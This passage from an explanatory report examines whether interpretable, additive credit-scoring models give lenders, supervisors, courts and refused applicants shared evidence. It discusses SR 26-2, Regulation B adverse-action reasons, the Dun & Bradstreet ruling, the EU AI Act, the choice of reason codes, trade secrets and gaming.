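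Two experiments from 2026 give further reasons not to rely on how confident people feel. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. Participants judged cases from five datasets with one of eight versions of Shapley values or with no explanation. None of the versions made their decisions more accurate, but explanations consistently made them more confident. Common measures of an explanation's quality, such as its faithfulness to the model or how few features it emphasized, poorly predicted whether people found it clear. The experiment did not include neural additive models, but a readable model's contributions can appear in a similar bar chart, so a lender should test whether such charts help its own staff.

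Experience doesn't guarantee better inspection either. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, asked 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists to explore data about Titanic passengers using SHAP charts. The novices answered 80.9% of the questions about the data and model correctly and the experts 74.2%, a small difference for groups of this size. The groups differed more in how they worked. Novices studied the charts thoroughly and let them guide the analysis, at the risk of relying on SHAP too much. Experts started with their own hypotheses and used the charts selectively, which made them more critical but less flexible. Naqvi and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches in a team. In an audit, one person could read every curve while another tested specific suspicions.

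## Giving every audience the same explanation

Data scientists, bank supervisors, courts and refused applicants may all need to know how a lender's model reached a decision. They can receive conflicting answers, for example if a developer uses Shapley values and the applicant's letter relies on LIME. One argument for readable models is that everyone can use the same evidence.

### The shared-evidence argument

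The argument has two premises:

1. For each decision, there is one exact record of how the model produced it.
2. Every explanation of the decision, whoever it is for, comes from that record.

If both are true, people who disagree about a decision are at least looking at the same numbers. For the lender's original model, the record would contain the applicant's three feature values, the constant of −2.0, the contributions of +0.9, +1.2 and +0.4, the total of 0.5 and the policy of refusing scores of 0 or more. If the applicant disputes a late payment, the loan officer, an auditor and a judge can all find the +1.2 and see that it would fall to +0.5 if that payment were removed.

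UMNAI's *Introducing Hybrid Intelligence*, a set of slides from the company that patented the partitioned network described earlier, presents a commercial version of this idea. The network produces a "local explanation object" together with each prediction. For the lender's two-rule model, it would look like this:

| Part of the record | Content for the applicant |
|---|---|
| Feature values | Debt-to-income ratio of 45%, 2 late payments, 3 years of credit history |
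| Rule that applies | Credit history under 5 years |
| Local model | F = −1.6 + 0.02D + 0.6L |
| Contributions | −1.6 (constant), +0.9 (debt), +1.2 (late payments) |
| Output | 0.5 |
| Outcome | Refusal |

A real UMNAI model has a separate set of rules for each feature or interaction, so its record would list several rules and the sum of their contributions. UMNAI wants its customers to turn these records into "stakeholder curated explanations" for different readers, and to store them, along with the later steps of each decision, in an audit log that nobody can alter.

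UMNAI describes the record as complete and "guaranteed to be correct". That is plausible for the arithmetic, because the network uses the numbers in the record to make the prediction. But the slides give no evidence that the records help different audiences understand a prediction or settle disputes.

Some of UMNAI's examples would be hard for most people to use. One local formula, apparently from a model of census incomes, has 12 coefficients for categories such as "never married" and "own child". Another has a coefficient of about −0.00004 for being white and a constant of −0.084. An auditor would want to know that race is in the formula. But the tiny coefficient may understate the effect of race, because the rules that select the formula may also depend on race, and that effect would be in the constant.

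An unalterable log can show that nobody changed a record after storing it, but not that the lender used that model to make the decision. To check that, outsiders would have to compare the records with a published model, or a supervisor would have to rerun the model.

A lender with a black box could also store one exact record of each decision: the inputs, the model version and the output. It could calculate Shapley values once, with fixed settings, and use them in every explanation, so that its staff and applicants would not receive conflicting attributions. The additive model has the further advantage that people can read its exact record.

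### What US bank supervisors may ask for

For 15 years, US banks followed guidance known as SR 11-7 on managing the risks of their models. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 26-2, replaced it. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance with two other bank regulators, the OCC and the FDIC, mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

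Under the guidance, banks validate a model by assessing whether its design is sound, comparing its outputs with real outcomes, and monitoring it while it is in use. The agencies suggest that, for some models, "interpretability measures" or a comparison with other models may be a more practical way to assess the design than evaluating its theory. A bank could therefore choose the comparison without calculating any attributions.

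SR 26-2 is not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticize a bank just for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance doesn't require a readable model, so the case for one has to rest on its usefulness to the bank.

The record of one refusal would help little with this work, because it contains only one point on each curve and doesn't show who later defaulted. A bank that buys its model from another company may not have the curves, since the Federal Reserve acknowledges that vendors may withhold code, data or methods. The bank should still try to understand the model's design and test its performance.

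The rules for examining credit models are still changing. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew 1997 guidance on credit scoring and announced that the agencies would seek public comment on banks' use of AI. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the OCC is giving its examiners a framework for reviewing AI, and that the Federal Reserve has warned that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending.

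An examiner can't find such a proxy in the record of a single decision and would need the group comparison described in the earlier audit. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a federal rule that took effect in July 2026 ended claims under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act based only on a policy's unequal effects on different groups. Lenders still can't use proxies to discriminate intentionally, and state laws or the Fair Housing Act may still allow such claims about unequal effects.

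### What refused applicants may ask for in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives applicants who are refused credit a right to specific reasons. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the two purposes the Senate gave for this right in 1976: lenders who know they must explain their decisions have less opportunity to discriminate, and applicants can learn where their credit falls short.

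Regulation B sets out the details. A lender cannot simply tell applicants that they failed its internal standards or did not reach the qualifying score. The official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, comes from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and adds several conditions:

- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
- The lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason, even if its connection with creditworthiness would puzzle the applicant.
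- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help.
- The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough.

So a lender could satisfy these rules with a letter that lists "number of late payments" and "length of credit history", without showing the applicant the +1.2 or the +0.4. The shared-evidence argument would apply to this applicant only if the lender disclosed more than Regulation B requires.

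The model's record may also be the wrong evidence. If an application passes the scoring stage but a loan officer refuses it, the CFPB requires the reasons to come from the officer's review. If the model uses a credit bureau's score as a feature, the record can show exactly how much that score contributed, but not how the bureau calculated it. PYMNTS notes that when a consumer report contributes to a refusal, the lender must name the company that supplied it, so a useful record would include the source of each feature value.

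According to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022), the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) said that lenders may not use algorithms that prevent them from accurately identifying the reasons for their decisions. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that lenders may not rely on the reasons in the CFPB's sample forms when these are inaccurate. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025.

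The duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, so withdrawing the circulars did not change it. Cooley's summary of the 2026 amendments to Regulation B doesn't mention any change to that duty.

It is unclear whether the CFPB has replaced its withdrawn Circular 2022-03. Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, reports that it published Circular 2026-03, with much the same message, on 5 May 2026. The CFPB's *Recent updates* page did not list this circular in early December 2026. This is weak evidence against the report, because the page may not cover circulars and, according to the compliance company Ncontracts, the agency has removed thousands of pages from its website since May. But the two circulars are so similar in number and content that the report could be a mistake. A lender should cite Regulation B, not the reported circular,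 as the source of its duty.

### What people may ask for in the European Union

The EU's highest court, the CJEU, considered a very similar question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found CK not creditworthy. Under the GDPR, people affected by certain fully automated decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". CK and Dun & Bradstreet disagreed about how much information that meant.

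An expert appointed by the Austrian court recommended giving CK four things: the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated with the same formula in the six months before and after CK's score, so that the information could be verified. An additive model's record and curves would supply all four things.

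The CJEU ruled that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to their data. But it also ruled that a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. It suggested that the Austrian court might accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result. The lender could write, "With one late payment instead of two, you would have qualified," and so could a lender with a black box.

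Another part of the case supports using a shared record. Dun & Bradstreet had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data equal weight, and the information it provided suggested CK was creditworthy. The Austrian court thought the assessment actually used had found the opposite. The CJEU held that, if so, the company had to explain the difference. This conflict could not have arisen if the company had derived CK's explanation from the record of the actual decision.

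Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* provides a newer right to an explanation. It covers organizations' decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess individuals' creditworthiness. The affected person can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR right, this one doesn't require the decision to be fully automated. The main elements of a decision could include a loan officer's judgement, which the model's record would not contain.

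The starting date of Article 86 is uncertain. The AI Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, but amendments passed in 2026 postponed the rules for this type of high-risk system to 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Another law firm, Steptoe, notes that obligations the amendments don't specifically address keep their original dates. Article 86 is in the Act's section on remedies, which suggests the earlier date, but the article depends on the definition of a high-risk system. Lenders need legal advice on which date applies, and the GDPR right applies in the meantime.

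Under the European Union's amending regulation, the AI Office can order the companies it supervises to provide access to their systems as well as explanations of them. This power covers systems such as those built into very large online platforms, so it would not normally apply to a lender's scoring model.

### Choosing the reasons for a refusal

Even with an exact model, a lender has to decide which contributions to report and in what order. The short reasons it reports are called reason codes. Each one depends on how much worse the applicant's value is than some comparison value.

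Regulation B's commentary describes two acceptable methods. For each factor, the lender can compare the applicant with the average of all applicants or with the average of those who only just qualified. The CFPB also accepts any method that gives substantially similar results. (The commentary assumes that higher scores are better, while a higher score in the lender's model means more risk, so the comparison runs in the opposite direction.)

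Suppose every module averages zero over all applicants, but among those who only just qualified, the averages are +0.8 for debt, +1.0 for late payments and +0.15 for credit history. These add up to 1.95, so the average score in this group is −0.05, just below the limit.

The lender could also compare the applicant with the best value people can realistically reach for each feature. Suppose these values are −0.3 for a low but common debt ratio, −0.45 for no late payments and −1.3 for a very long credit history. The table shows the gaps, with the largest in bold.

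| Compared with | Debt (+0.9) | Late payments (+1.2) | Credit history (+0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant | 0.9 | **1.2** | 0.4 |
| Applicants who only just qualified | 0.1 | 0.2 | **0.25** |
| Best realistic values | 1.2 | 1.65 | **1.7** |
| Best realistic values, but with no debt (−1.0) | **1.9** | 1.65 | 1.7 |

Comparing the applicant with the average applicant puts late payments first and the short credit history last. Comparing them with applicants who only just qualified puts credit history first. Regulation B allows both methods, and both use the same exact contributions. Measuring from the best realistic values gives the same order as the second method. But if the lender also assumed that an applicant could have no debt, debt would come first, which matches neither of the approved methods.

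With only three features, the lender could avoid most of this problem by listing all three. A lender with 30 features cannot list them all in a letter that gives four reasons, so its choice of method can determine whether a factor appears. This is similar to choosing a baseline in SHAP, except that the lender makes the choice after the model has produced an exact breakdown.

Applicants also can't tell from the order what to do next. An applicant rejected mainly for a short credit history may have to wait decades to reach the −1.3, whereas removing one mistaken late payment would reverse the decision immediately. A lender that wants to help should describe such a change separately from the reasons.

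Interactions make the choice harder. In the version of the model with a pair module, debt and late payments together add 0.6. The lender could list the combination as a separate reason, or divide the 0.6 equally between the two, as Shapley values do. The first option is closer to what the model calculates, but an applicant may wonder why the letter mentions late payments twice.

The lender should therefore choose a method before it scores anyone, apply it to every applicant and include it in the record. An auditor could then recalculate the reasons and check how often the other approved method would have given different ones.

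### Turning the record into something people can use

People cannot answer every question about a model from a single record. This table shows how much the record of one refusal would help different readers.

| Reader | Typical question | What the record of one refusal offers |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Does the late-payment curve have a plausible shape? | One point on the curve |
| Supervisor | Do people with a predicted risk of 62% default about 62% of the time? | One prediction without an outcome |
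| Auditor | Which module causes the difference between two groups? | One case, useful only when combined with many others |
| Refused applicant | Which facts counted against me, and are they correct? | Almost everything, once the lender has put it into plain language |
| Judge | Did the lender give the applicant its real reasons? | The real contributions, if the record is authentic |

Supporters of shared evidence could reply that their argument requires only that each reader's version can be traced to the same source. That works for readers who need more cases, such as an auditor, who can combine thousands of records. But it doesn't help the supervisor, who needs to know what happened to borrowers later. A broader source, including the full curves, the training data and later outcomes, would serve more of these readers, but it would be much more than a record of each decision.

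Plain-language summaries can also introduce mistakes that the model did not make. In the two-rule model, for example, the refused applicant's record lists contributions from debt and late payments but none from credit history, which appears only in the rule. If the lender's software wrote letters from the contributions alone, every number would come from an exact record, but the letters would leave out credit history. Yet the same applicant with 5 years of history would have scored −0.9 and received the loan.

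Liput recommends that lenders document how they translate a model's outputs into explanations for consumers, so that reviewers can check the reasoning independently. A lender with an additive model could automate much of this check with software that recalculates the contributions for each letter, applies the chosen comparison and confirms that the letter names the right factors. A lender with a black-box model could run a similar check against stored attributions, but would also have to test whether the attributions were faithful to the model.

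No such check can establish whether applicants understand the letter. At a 2020 CFPB event on improving these notices, some participants proposed telling people how to improve their chances next time, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook. Others proposed chatbots, personal videos and links to educational material. These proposals are not evidence that any of the designs worked.

In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) asked 199 members of the public to use different interfaces to understand a university admissions algorithm. People understood the algorithm better when they could see its inner workings or change the inputs and watch the result. Changing the inputs helped more but took longer. Neither the interface nor a better understanding affected how much people trusted the algorithm's decisions.

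This supports showing people how a model works, but also letting them experiment with it, which a black box allows too. A lender could offer a calculator in which applicants enter a different debt ratio or number of late payments. With an additive model, the calculator could also show which contribution changed.

Other experiments suggest that no single style suits every purpose. *It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) tested several styles of explanation on decisions such as loans and insurance. The style affected how just a decision seemed to people mainly when they could compare several styles. *Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao and colleagues, 2019) asked more than 160 online workers to judge the fairness of a machine-learning model. Different styles were better at exposing different problems, such as unfairness throughout the model or unequal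 treatment in particular cases.

These participants were judging decisions about other people. Someone who has just lost a chance to buy a home may read an explanation more carefully, or may be too upset to study it. The experiments also did not compare a letter derived from an additive model with one derived from post-hoc attributions. A lender would have to test both letters on its own applicants, measuring whether they can identify a factual error or correctly predict what would change the decision. The earlier experiments with data scientists showed that readers' confidence is a poor substitute for such tests.

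### Trade secrets and gaming

Disclosing an additive model's contributions could reveal the model to competitors more quickly than disclosing a black box's predictions. The lender's late-payment module has only three outputs, so records from three applicants with zero, one and two late payments would reveal all of it. Debt ratio and credit history take more values, but a competitor with a few hundred records could draw their curves quite accurately. Letters that name the factors without giving their contributions would reveal much less.

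Under EU law, a company cannot settle this conflict alone. In CK's case, Dun & Bradstreet argued that its trade secrets limited what it had to disclose. According to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, an authority or court examines the protected information in private, weighs the company's interests against the applicant's, and decides how much the applicant may see. The data protection site datenschutz notizen reports that Austria's rule, which generally denied access that would reveal a trade secret, is unlawful under EU law.

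This arrangement gives people different explanations based on the same evidence. The authority can check the applicant's summary against the full record, but the applicant has to trust that check.

Applicants could also use an explanation to improve their score without becoming more likely to repay. If the lender revealed that risk falls sharply at 5 years of history, an applicant might ask a relative to add them to an old credit card account, which could lengthen the history in their file. Paying off debt, by contrast, can make repayment easier, so a lender should welcome that response to an explanation.

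The danger of manipulation therefore depends more on the features than on the type of model. A lender could replace features that are easy to manipulate. In the United States, lenders already have to disclose their principal reasons for denying credit. Applicants can also manipulate a black box by comparing their results and working out which changes help.

The risk of gaming is a stronger objection when the person affected may be trying to deceive the model. UMNAI proposes giving fraud investigators a complete account of why a transaction looked suspicious. A suspect given the same account could learn how to avoid detection. An organization could still let a supervisor see the full record, but would have good reason to tell the suspect less.

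### When the lender and the applicant want different things

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that conflicts of interest between the provider and the recipient of an explanation undermine post-hoc explanations. The paper distinguishes these adversarial situations from cooperative ones, such as a developer looking for faults in a model. In an adversarial situation, a refused loan applicant may want grounds to challenge the decision, while the lender wants to defend it.

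Post-hoc explanations depend on the method and its settings, and there is usually no correct explanation to compare them against. The provider can therefore choose a convenient one, and the recipient cannot prove it wrong. Bordt, Finck and colleagues conclude that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable for achieving the law's transparency goals in these situations. They recommend more discussion of what each legal duty is meant to achieve, because other measures may often achieve it better.

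An additive model removes part of this freedom. Once the lender has trained its model, it cannot reduce the contribution of late payments by widening a neighbourhood or changing the background data. If it reports a false contribution, anyone who has the model's curves can detect the error.

But the lender can still choose how to turn the contributions into reasons. Suppose its letters list two reasons, and it knows that its credit-history module lowers recent immigrants' chances of approval but would rather not draw attention to this. Comparing the applicant with the average gives late payments and debt as the reasons, while comparing them with people who only just qualified gives credit history and late payments. The lender could choose the first method, which leaves out credit history, and truthfully say that it used an exact model and an approved procedure.

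It could also make the choice earlier, during training. In the late-fee example, a lender that preferred to blame the fees could choose model C over model A and then faithfully record that model's contributions. But it would have to use the same model for everyone, so it couldn't tailor the contributions to each applicant.

A lender using a black-box model could accept a similar restriction by publishing its explanation method, settings and random seed in advance. It could not then pick a different explanation for each complaint, although the method could still misrepresent the model. For either kind of model, an auditor would need to see the alternatives the lender tried and rejected, because the auditor cannot tell from the final model's records whether the lender chose it for its accuracy or because the reasons it gives for decisions are convenient.
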